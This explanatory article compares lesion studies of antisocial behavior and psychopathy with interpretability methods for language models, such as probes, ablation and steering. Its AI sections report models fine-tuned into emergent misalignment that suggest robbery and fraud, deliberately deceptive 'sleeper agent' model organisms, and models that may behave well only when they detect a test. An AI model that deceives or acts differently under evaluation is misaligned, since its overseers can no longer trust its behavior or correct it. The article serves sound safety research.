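# What the neuroscience of antisocial behavior can and cannot offer AI interpretability

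## What is being looked for in brains and in networks

The neuroscience of antisocial behavior is the study of how brain structure and activity relate to conduct that violates other people's rights, such as violence, fraud and persistent lying. Its evidence comes from patients whose character changed after a brain injury, brain scans of prisoners and volunteers, and animal experiments. AI interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, above all large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some interpretability researchers now look inside these models for the source of bad conduct, including deceiving the people who use or supervise them.

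Both fields look for a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A person who lies once under pressure is not necessarily deceitful, and neither is a model that gives one false answer. The disposition studied in people is called antisocial, while in models it is usually called misaligned, which means that the model tends to act against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them. The methods can look very similar. A neurologist observes what a patient can no longer do after a tumor has destroyed part of the frontal lobe, and an interpretability researcher deletes part of a network and observes what the network no longer does.

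### Antisocial behavior, psychopathy and acquired sociopathy

Antisocial behavior refers to acts, which a person can commit without having any disorder. Antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who commit them persistently. *Cultivating conscience*, a 2021 article on treating adolescents and young adults, describes it as a pervasive pattern of disregarding and violating other people's rights that starts by early adolescence and lasts into adult life. The article puts the rate at 2 to 3 percent in the general population, compared with 47 percent of men and 21 percent of women in prison samples. The DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, also requires that the patient be at least 18 and have had conduct disorder (a pattern of serious rule-breaking) in childhood, as *The 'antisocial' person* explains.

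Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse with impulsive, antisocial conduct. The standard forensic measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which an assessor uses to rate a person on 20 items, based on an interview and records. According to *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism*, the DSM criteria for ASPD rest largely on behavior, such as recklessness and lawbreaking, whereas the PCL-R also covers grandiosity, shallow emotion and other features of a person's inner life. A man with a long record of fights and thefts may therefore meet the criteria for ASPD and still feel guilty about them.

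The current DSM treats psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) as synonyms. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) argue against this in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*. Many people with ASPD are not high in psychopathic traits (their review conservatively estimates that a third are), and a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not meet the criteria for ASPD. Psychopathic traits also lie on a continuum, so the number of "psychopaths" depends on the instrument and the cut-off. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a 2026 review, estimates the prevalence at 4.5 percent of adults overall, but at about 1.2 percent when assessors use the PCL-R. Any claim about "the psychopathic brain" therefore depends in part on which instrument researchers used to select the people they scanned.

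Acquired sociopathy is antisocial behavior that begins after brain damage in a person who did not show it before. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio coined the term in 1985 for a patient known as EVR, a comptroller at a home-building firm. After surgeons removed a tumor from beneath his frontal lobes, he still performed normally on cognitive tests, but he lost his tact and social judgment, he went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, EVR had learned social rules and followed them for most of his life, whereas people whose psychopathy develops from childhood never learn them. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* notes similarities between the two forms, but also that the acquired form tends to lack overt violence and crime. Cases like EVR's are therefore weaker evidence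 about how callous offenders develop than the shared vocabulary suggests.

### The brain regions and how researchers measure them

The two brain regions that come up most often are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the amygdala. The vmPFC is the lower part of the frontal lobes near the midline, above the eye sockets. It contributes to valuing options and to social conduct. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that contributes to learning about threat and recognizing distress in others.

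*Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* (Berretta, Manni and Soligo, 2026) describes how the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) fit into larger networks. The amygdala helps to detect quickly whether an event matters for survival. The vmPFC belongs to a network that supplies social and autobiographical context, which a person uses to infer what others intend and judge whether an act would be appropriate. Other frontal regions then dampen the emotional reaction and keep it in proportion. On this account, a head injury that tears the fibers connecting these regions leaves the amygdala over-reactive and without this dampening, which makes the patient prone to reactive aggression.

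That account does not carry over directly to psychopathy. Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, found studies in which people with psychopathy showed less amygdala activity than others when they were treated unfairly in a game. "Amygdala dysfunction" can therefore mean too much response in one literature and too little in another. The word "amygdala" is also imprecise, since it covers at least 13 subnuclei by Berretta and colleagues' count. They describe animal experiments on one subnucleus in which stimulating inhibitory neurons promoted aggression while stimulating excitatory neurons did not.

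Structural MRI measures anatomy. A strong magnet and radio pulses produce signals that differ between tissues, and software uses these signals to estimate properties such as the volume of gray matter (the tissue that holds most of the cell bodies of neurons) in a region. Diffusion MRI, a related technique, tracks the movement of water along nerve fibers to estimate how intact the connections between regions are. Functional MRI measures neurons' activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in activity by a few seconds. Each point in the image averages over a very large number of cells. Researchers usually compare two conditions, such as fair and unfair offers, and map the regions where the signal differs.

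All of these scans observe people without intervening, so if a group with high PCL-R scores has a smaller amygdala on average, the difference could be a cause of their conduct, a consequence of how they have lived, or a by-product of something else, such as drug use. A null finding (no statistically significant effect) is also ambiguous, because a small study can miss a real difference. Johanson and colleagues reviewed 118 MRI studies of psychopathic traits and related conditions and described the results as mixed, with no consensus.

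A lesion is localized damage to brain tissue from a stroke, a tumor, surgery or a blow, and lesion studies examine how patients changed afterwards. Because the damage comes before the change, these studies are better evidence of cause than scans are. But researchers can't choose the site of the damage, lesions seldom follow the borders of a brain region, and records of the patient's earlier character are often thin. Patients with similar symptoms may also have damage in quite different places. Lesion network mapping addresses this last problem by using a map of connections in healthy brains to test whether scattered lesions all belong to one network.

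### From text to activations

A language model's software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each vector and applies further calculations, so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether the earlier text is about money or a river. The final layer converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

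The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they change with every input. The weights, which determine how each layer calculates, are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

A direction is a pattern across many activations, written as a vector. Researchers hope that its strength tracks one property of the text or of the model's behavior. A common way to find a direction is to record activations while a model processes deceptive statements and honest ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The researcher then labels the result a "deception direction", but it may track length or rudeness instead if the deceptive statements were also longer or ruder than the honest ones.

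A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, that for one token they were (2, 1, 2), and that the deception direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length one. To project the activations onto the direction, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8

The score of 2.8 is the strength of the direction at that token. Most interpretability tools use a number of this kind.

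A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from activations. In the simplest case it compares the score with a threshold. If researchers use labeled examples to set the threshold at 2, the probe classifies the token above as deceptive. Like a brain scan, a probe only records activity, and it may read a property that the model does not use.

Ablation removes or neutralizes a component or direction so that researchers can see what behavior changes. To ablate the deception direction from (2, 1, 2), they would subtract 2.8 times the direction, which leaves (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose score on that direction is zero. Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. Adding five times the direction turns (2, 1, 2) into (5, 1, 6) and raises the score to 7.8. If the model then lies more often, and lies less when researchers subtract the direction,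 they have evidence that the direction influences lying. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent.

Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another. A researcher might run a model on one prompt that leads to an honest answer and another that leads to a lie, then copy the activations at a single layer and token from the honest run into the dishonest one. If the model no longer lies, those activations carry at least part of the difference between the two runs.

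With a probe, the researcher must decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It is called sparse because almost all of the dictionary's entries are at zero for any given token. Researchers name an entry only after training, by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and obtained a dictionary of 2.1 million entries. Nobody reads a whole dictionary of that size, so choosing which entries to examine becomes a large part of the method.

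### Misalignment that appears by surprise, and misalignment made to order

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Wang and colleagues recount that in the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious replies to prompts unrelated to code.

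Wang and colleagues found the same kind of effect with different training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. The model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting currency. Bad advice about cars does not imply anything about robbery, so the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of cars. To learn what changed, researchers have to compare the model's activations before and after training.

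In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait so that they can study the trait. Biologists use the term for species, such as the fruit fly, that they study in place of ones that are harder to study. One well-known example in AI is the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained to behave deceptively to test whether safety techniques would remove the behavior. Model organisms are convenient because researchers know what trait they put in, but this doesn't establish whether a trait put there on purpose has the same internal form as one that arises unplanned.

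### Why behavior is not enough

Psychiatrists and AI developers have reason to examine brains and networks rather than judge by conduct alone, because the dispositions they are looking for include deceit. Chinchilla and colleagues observe that some people with psychopathic traits live for years within the bounds of conventional society while harming the people around them. Questionnaires have a similar weakness, since they rely on manipulative people to report their own manipulation honestly.

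Similarly, if a model's computations distinguish a test from real use, good behavior in the test may not predict behavior elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that such evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but the reviewers were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the models themselves, so their doubt concerns the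 strength of the evidence. They did not report a hidden disposition.

Researchers in both fields want a reliable internal marker of a harmful disposition. In medicine, a biomarker is a biological measurement that indicates a condition reliably enough for use on individuals. The counterpart in AI would be a probe that separated misaligned models from aligned ones, however they behaved under test. But developing a marker involves some circularity, because researchers need people or models that they already know to have the disposition, and they usually know it from behavior. Model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given such a disposition, partly avoid this problem because their makers have at least some knowledge of the trait that does not depend on observing the behavior.

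### The analogy as its proponents put it

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit case for learning about models from antisocial people. They argue that "biological misalignment precedes artificial misalignment". In their account, cheating, deception and manipulation are widespread in nature because evolution has often rewarded individuals for them. In humans these tendencies take a stable form in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, traits that psychologists have long measured. If misalignment recurs in systems that must deal with other agents, they reason, it should also be expected in AI as capabilities grow, and the study of each kind of misalignment should be able to inform the other. Their evidence is behavioral, from models fine-tuned on personality questionnaires, and they leave the internal mechanisms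 to future work.

A simpler explanation for much of the resemblance is that language models learn from human writing, which includes many liars and swindlers and many descriptions of them. A model could reproduce the profile of a manipulative person because it has absorbed how such people talk, without sharing any mechanism with their brains. Lulla and colleagues consider their results consistent with models having picked up psychological features from human writing. If misalignment instead arises in any capable agent that lives among others, it should also appear in systems that never saw human examples. If models inherit it from text, personality psychology may describe them fairly well even though the neuroscience of the amygdala does not describe them at all.

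It helps to ask separately whether findings and methods carry over from brains to AI models. A finding carries over if something true of antisocial people, such as the association between manipulation and a lack of concern for others' distress, is also true of misaligned models. A method carries over if an inference, such as the one from damage to function, succeeds or fails in networks for the same reasons as in brains. One may carry over without the other. Neuroscientists mostly look for brain regions and interpretability researchers for directions in activation space, so a model may contain nothing that corresponds to a vmPFC. Yet drawing a conclusion about one individual from a difference between group averages is the same error in both fields.

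## What brain damage shows about antisocial behavior

Neurologists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what changes when it is damaged. If a person behaved well before an injury and badly after it, and people with injuries elsewhere in the brain did not change in that way, the injured tissue probably contributed something that good behavior requires. This inference is stronger when others knew the person well before the injury, researchers can map the damage precisely, and few people with the same damage behave normally.

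### Gage and EVR

The most famous patient is Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod up through his cheek and out of the top of his head. He survived, but his physician, John Harlow, later wrote that Gage, who had been capable and well liked, had become rude, impatient and unable to carry out his plans. The review *The neurobiology of moral sense* treats the case as unequivocal proof that moral judgment requires particular brain systems.

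The historical record is too thin to support that. Harlow published his main description in 1868, after Gage had died, and nobody ever gave Gage a psychological test. Later writers embellished the story. Gage worked for several years as a stagecoach driver in Chile, which would have been difficult for a man with no self-control. Nobody performed an autopsy, and researchers who reconstructed the rod's path from his skull have disagreed about whether it damaged one frontal lobe or both. The case is good evidence that frontal damage can change a person's character, but poor evidence about which tissue matters or how long the change lasts.

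The evidence on EVR, the comptroller whose case gave acquired sociopathy its name, is much better. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount that an operation at age 35 damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides. He had been prudent and responsible before the operation. Afterwards he lost work because he was unreliable and disorganized, began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner, and eventually moved in with his parents. Some people thought he was malingering because he still did well on cognitive tests. The change was still present eight years later, though most of the harm fell on EVR himself.

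Ten years before the report on EVR, Blumer and Benson described similar patients and called their condition "pseudopsychopathy". These patients were disinhibited and brash, but also apathetic, and apathy is not among the 20 items of the PCL-R. Schneider and Koenigs list the reliable changes in a larger group of people with vmPFC damage on both sides: blunted emotion, irritability, poor decisions, inappropriate social behavior, difficulty pursuing goals and lack of insight.

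### The Iowa gambling task and somatic markers

Patients like EVR pass tests that have clear instructions and right answers, so researchers began to build less structured ones. In the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994, a player draws cards from four decks to win play money. Two decks pay $100 per card, but every ten cards from either deck also bring $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 per card, with $250 in penalties for every ten cards, for a net gain of $250.

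Healthy players gradually move to the low-paying decks. They also begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad deck, and electrodes detect this as a rise in skin conductance. Patients with vmPFC damage keep drawing from the bad decks and show no such rise.

Under Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, bodily reactions to past gains and losses return when a person considers a similar option and steer them away from bad choices before they finish deliberating. The vmPFC links the option to the bodily reaction. A patient without this link could explain why a business deal is risky and still sign it, because the risk produces no feeling of alarm.

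The main criticism challenges the assumption that players cannot consciously work out which decks are good. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned players more closely during the game and found that, by the time players chose well, they could usually say which decks were better. If so, players do not need an unconscious bodily signal to choose well, and they may sweat because of what they already know.

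The patients' failure also has a simpler explanation. The bad decks look attractive at first because their penalties come later, so a player has to learn a preference and then reverse it. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with vmPFC damage played normally. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, can also impair performance. Schneider and Koenigs nonetheless argue for a distinct role for the vmPFC, citing a study of 344 patients in which poor performance was most strongly associated with vmPFC damage. But even a deficit specific to vmPFC damage would be only indirectly relevant to antisocial behavior, since the task measures how well people look after their own money.

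### Damage in infancy

EVR was 35 when his brain was damaged, so he had already had time to learn how to behave. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults, a woman and a man, whose prefrontal damage dated from infancy. A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a frontal tumor from the man when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. Both stole, lied and were aggressive. They showed little remorse and did not respond to punishment. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

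Anderson and colleagues concluded that early damage may prevent people from acquiring social and moral knowledge. They studied only two patients, which is too few to establish this. But Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later found, in a larger group, that people with early vmPFC damage were unusually willing to endorse harmful acts that served their own interests.

A much older case fits only partly. In *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the life of JP, who was born in Kentucky in 1912 after a difficult 22-hour labor. At two and a half he wandered as far as a mile from home without fear. At school he alternated between exaggerated courtesy and exposing himself to other children. He lied, stole and had no friends, and in 1926 a clinic called him a "juvenile psychopath" and blamed his upbringing. Seven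 years later, surgeons opened his skull and found no right prefrontal lobe and extensive degeneration on the left. Benjamin and colleagues found a film of his brain being examined after his death, and judged that massive bleeding around birth had destroyed the tissue.

JP's IQ was 97, and his doctors reported that he had an excellent sense of right and wrong in the abstract, which counts against the idea that early damage necessarily prevents moral learning. His brain damage also extended well beyond the vmPFC. His father beat him and expected him to act like an adult when he was a small child, so his upbringing may have contributed to his behavior, though the clinic was wrong to treat it as the whole explanation.

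### Moral judgment after vmPFC damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients with adult-onset vmPFC damage on both sides, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Participants answered yes or no to 50 written scenarios. Eighteen involved no moral question. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people toward one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, which were more upsetting, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

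The groups differed only on the personal dilemmas. The odds that a vmPFC patient would say yes (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) were 2.81 times those of healthy people and 3.30 times those of the other patients. If healthy people said yes 40 percent of the time, vmPFC patients would say yes about 65 percent of the time.

The difference came from 13 dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The vmPFC patients said yes more often than both comparison groups in all 13. The other eight dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, were easy for the comparison groups, who refused almost unanimously. All six vmPFC patients also refused in all eight.

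Koenigs and colleagues infer that the patients still know the rules against harming people and for saving lives, but lack the emotional aversion that normally settles a conflict between them. The patients accepted harm that saved more people but rejected selfish harm as firmly as anyone else, although the result is sometimes taken as a sign of callousness.

One complication is that patients with vmPFC damage are also more likely than others to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer means neither player gets any money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Koenigs and colleagues reply that vmPFC damage weakens concern for others but also makes patients quick to anger when provoked. Another complication is that the ultimatum game involved real money but the dilemmas were hypothetical,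 so nobody knows what the patients would do if they faced such a dilemma in real life.

The other complication is that these patients judge actions mostly by their outcomes rather than intentions, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, so their verdicts on accidents and failed attempts at harm are abnormal. They may favor saving five people partly because they focus on results, not only because pushing someone doesn't upset them.

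### People without a working amygdala

A faulty amygdala is not enough to make someone a psychopath, because a person can lose both amygdalae without becoming one. The best-known patient with this loss is SM, an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that can leave calcium deposits in the amygdala. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) took her to an exotic pet store, where she handled a snake and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones, and to a haunted house, where the monsters made her laugh. She reported almost no fear, but she felt other emotions, and she does not have the callous, predatory character of a psychopath. She could still feel fear in some circumstances, and she panicked when researchers later had her inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation.

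SM's disease destroyed nearly the whole amygdala on both sides. In South Africa, a variant of the disease can damage only the basolateral amygdala, a group of nuclei that receives much of the amygdala's input from the cortex, and leave the central and medial nuclei intact. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) gave an Afrikaans translation of Koenigs and colleagues' 50 scenarios to five people with this damage and eleven matched controls from the same region.

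The five were far less willing than the controls to sacrifice anyone. In dilemmas that involved a death, they answered yes 61 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of 15 points. None of the five would flip a switch to divert a trolley from five people toward one, but all eleven controls would. They also refused to sacrifice one person to test a vaccine that could save millions. When the researchers asked about the trolley, four said they understood the consequences but found the act too distressing, and the fifth could not give a reason. None of them had a psychiatric disorder. In an earlier experiment, they had entrusted strangers with twice as much money as controls did, without expecting a fair return.

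This is close to the opposite of psychopathy. Van Honk and colleagues suggest that the basolateral amygdala calculates the value of outcomes and restrains other regions that react to the act itself. On their account, without it, the aversion to killing someone always outweighs the value of the outcome. The explanation relies heavily on rodent experiments, and with a sample of five, chance could have had a large effect on the result.

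Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, studied how quickly generosity falls as the recipient becomes more socially distant. It fell faster in people with basolateral damage, and neither empathy nor personality explained the difference. The same kind of damage thus accompanied unusual generosity in an earlier task and a sharper preference for close people in this one. Kalenscher and colleagues had expected the region to adjust prosocial behavior to the recipient, rather than to be necessary for it.

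These patients show that loss of the amygdala is not sufficient for psychopathy, though it could still contribute. An amygdala that responds weakly or in the wrong situations might do more harm than a missing one, because it still sends signals to the rest of the brain. The calcium deposits in Urbach-Wiethe disease also build up gradually, often from childhood, which gives other regions time to compensate. In Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters*, the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Phelps compares the amygdala to Grand Central Station rather than to a switch for fear. If she is right, damage to some of its nuclei may affect behavior differently from damage to all of them.

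### Single and double dissociation

When damage to one region impairs task X but spares task Y, neurologists call the pattern a single dissociation. EVR's poor decisions and good test scores are an example. Task X may just be harder, in which case damage almost anywhere would affect it first. The pattern therefore doesn't show that X depends on the region and Y does not.

A double dissociation answers that objection by adding a second group of patients, with damage to a different region, who fail Y and pass X. Difficulty cannot explain both results, because X would have to be harder than Y for one group and easier for the other. In one human example, people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes above the eyes, have trouble learning which of two card decks brings more reward, but learn normally which of two hand movements does. People with damage to the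 anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, show the reverse pattern.

The studies of moral dilemmas do not quite reach this standard. Damage to the vmPFC made people more willing to sacrifice someone, and damage to the basolateral amygdala made them less willing, so the effect cannot be a general consequence of brain damage. But opposite effects on a single task do not establish two separate abilities. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, also found a reluctance to sacrifice in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, so this reluctance is not specific to amygdala damage. The patients with hippocampal damage also showed stronger emotional arousal during the task.

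Even a perfect double dissociation establishes only that two abilities can break down separately. The damaged region might carry out the impaired ability itself, or it might contain the connections through which two other regions communicate.

### How often damage leads to antisocial behavior

Doctors publish case reports about patients whose behavior is remarkable, and rarely about those who remain considerate after having a frontal tumor removed. Case reports therefore show that antisocial behavior can follow vmPFC damage, but not how often it does. Group studies are also small. Schneider and Koenigs map lesions from eight of them, each with between five and ten vmPFC patients.

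The Vietnam Head Injury Study avoids much of this problem because veterans were enrolled because of their wounds rather than their conduct. Grafman and colleagues (1996) compared 279 veterans who had penetrating head injuries with 57 uninjured ones, using reports from the men and their relatives. Those with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes scored higher on scales of aggression and violence than uninjured men and men with damage elsewhere. Most of the aggression was verbal rather than physical. These results support a link between the region and aggression, but they don't show that damage there typically leads to violent crime. Among the same veterans, vmPFC damage was also associated with lower rates of depression.

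Frontotemporal dementia causes the frontal and temporal lobes to waste away, and its behavioral variant begins with changes in personality and conduct. Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of a large American memory clinic and found criminal behavior that had begun during the illness in 64 of 171 patients with this variant (37 percent), compared with 42 of 545 patients with Alzheimer's disease (8 percent). Offenses among patients with the behavioral variant included theft, traffic violations, unwanted sexual advances, trespassing and public urination. Brain disease can evidently lead law-abiding people to commit offenses at a high rate, although clinic patients may have more severe problems than others with the disease.

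The dementia spreads through many regions, so it is harder to tell which tissue is responsible. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients approved of harm more often in the easy personal dilemmas, the kind in which all six vmPFC patients had rejected it. Their answers were associated with vmPFC volume, but also with activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Damage limited to the vmPFC may therefore not be enough to remove the aversion to selfish harm.

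### Cells or passing fibers

A lesion can affect brain regions beyond its borders on a scan, because it can cut nerve fibers that pass through or beneath the damaged cortex on their way elsewhere. Researchers encountered this problem when studying the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. The inner part of this region belongs to what human lesion studies call the vmPFC.

For decades, researchers removed the orbitofrontal cortex from monkeys by suction, a method called aspiration. Afterwards the monkeys were slow to abandon a choice that was no longer rewarded, and they were less afraid of snakes. Many neuroscientists concluded that the region inhibits impulses and regulates emotion, and they used this to explain acquired sociopathy in people.

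In *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013) tested whether the missing cells were responsible. They injected the orbitofrontal cortex of seven rhesus macaques with toxins that kill nerve cells but spare passing fibers, destroying about 77 percent of the region on average. Twelve macaques without surgery served as controls. The researchers also had results from earlier experiments on three macaques with aspiration lesions of similar size and ten controls.

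The first task, object reversal learning, measured flexibility. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which covered half a peanut. Once it chose correctly nearly every time, the researchers moved the reward to the other object. They did this nine times. Monkeys with toxin lesions adapted as quickly as controls, while those with aspiration lesions made many more errors.

In the fear test, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake, a toy spider or a neutral object to get food. Monkeys with toxin lesions hesitated in front of the snake as long as controls did. Monkeys with aspiration lesions had shown much less fear in earlier work, although differences in procedure prevented a direct statistical comparison.

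The remaining task measured whether a monkey could update the value of an object. The monkey first learned which objects covered one food and which covered another. The researchers then let it eat as much as it wanted of one food and offered it a choice between objects from the two groups. Control monkeys shifted toward objects that covered the food they still wanted. Monkeys with either type of lesion shifted much less, even though they could tell the foods apart. This result rules out the possibility that the toxin lesions were too mild to affect behavior.

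The researchers then used suction to remove a strip of cortex only 3 millimeters wide at the back of the orbitofrontal region. Two of the three monkeys had been controls, and one already had a toxin lesion. After the operation, they performed poorly at reversal learning despite their earlier practice, and readily reached past a moving snake. The removal had reproduced both classic effects, most likely because many fibers converge there. Other work had found that damage to the neighboring ventral prefrontal cortex impaired reversal learning but not value updating. Together with the toxin lesion results, this is a double dissociation, and it places flexibility in a different region from the one given in textbooks.

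A later experiment identified one set of fibers that suction cuts. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, used suction to remove the orbitofrontal cortex on one side in three macaques, then stained the brains for an enzyme found where fibers release the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The front part of the anterior cingulate cortex contained less of the enzyme on the operated side, although its tissue looked intact. The researchers did not test behavior because the monkeys had surgery on only one side, so a link between these fibers and the lost abilities remains a hypothesis.

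Human brain injuries also damage fibers. Eldridge and colleagues name tumor removal, strokes and ruptured aneurysms as possible causes of the same hidden damage. EVR had a tumor removed, as did two of the six patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues. The other four had ruptured aneurysms. These patients' changed judgments are real, but the cause could lie partly in regions that look healthy on a scan. Rudebeck and colleagues conclude that researchers need to reassess the supposed link between the orbitofrontal cortex, inhibition and several psychiatric disorders, including psychopathy. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods for researchers who study human patients, uses the same experiments to warn about damage to white matter.

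One limit of the toxin experiment is that permanent damage allows a brain to reorganize before testing, so a spared ability may depend on regions that have compensated for the loss. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, researchers temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of two macaques with a drug that acts on engineered receptors, and the monkeys became worse at updating the value of items through direct experience. Rudebeck and colleagues acknowledge that the region may play a minor role in reversal learning in intact macaques, and that studies of marmosets and rodents have found deficits, possibly because the species differ.

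The ability most plausibly depends on a wider network. When nine macaques learned reversal tasks in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, their gray matter changed at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and in three other frontal regions. The orbitofrontal cortex also retains some role in emotion. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Underlies Consolidation of Pavlovian Anticipatory Arousal Responses* used lesions that spare fibers and reports that the region contributes to bodily arousal before an expected event. This role is closer to Damasio's somatic markers than to a general brake on impulses.

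### Lost restraint and psychopathy

Human lesion studies support the claim that brain damage can remove restraint from a person who previously had it. The evidence from veterans and dementia patients makes it unlikely that a few striking cases created a false impression. However, because of the fiber problem, we can be much less confident that restraint resides in the vmPFC than that damage there can remove it.

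Patients with vmPFC damage resemble psychopaths most closely in emotion. In the study by Koenigs and colleagues, a clinician who did not know the hypotheses rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and relatives' reports. Five of the six patients were severely impaired on all three. Both conditions also commonly involve impulsivity and irresponsibility. But psychopathy usually includes deliberate manipulation from an early age, whereas patients injured as adults tend to be disorganized, easily angered and bad at protecting their own interests.

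People with early damage resemble psychopaths more closely, since they never behaved normally as adults. Even JP, whom a clinic labeled a psychopath, fits the description imperfectly. He pawned his mother's rings and once left a date in a restaurant and took her purse to Alabama. But when he stole a car, he typically drove it in whatever direction it was facing until it ran out of fuel, then called his parents to pick him up.

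## Removing parts of a model as a counterpart to brain damage

Ablation is the interpretability researcher's version of a lesion. Unlike neurologists studying brain damage, researchers can choose exactly what to remove, test the same model before and after, repeat the experiment thousands of times and put the missing part back. But inferring a part's function from the effects of damage can fail in models for many of the same reasons as in patients.

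### Four kinds of ablation

Researchers mostly ablate attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Let a(x) be the vector that one component adds to a token's vector when the model processes a text x. To ablate the component, a researcher replaces a(x) with another vector and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

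The simplest replacement is zero:

a(x) → 0

Zero is not always neutral. If a component's output normally stays close to 5, later components never received a zero during training, and they may malfunction for that reason alone. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over N texts instead:

a(x) → ā = [a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(x_N)] / N

This keeps the component's usual level and removes whatever was specific to the text x. The average may still be a value that never occurs, however. If a component always outputs either 0 or 10, its mean could be 5. Resample ablation avoids this by copying the component's output from a run on a different text, x′:

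a(x) → a(x′)

The replacement is now a value the model actually produces, but it carries information from a different text, so the result depends on which text the researcher picked. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied considerably between them.

The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats this value as a dose given to the model, and shows that setting a component to zero or to its mean can push it outside its normal range.

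The remaining method removes a direction rather than a component, by the subtraction already shown for the deception direction. For a token's vector h and a direction v of length one, the general formula is:

h → h − (h · v)v

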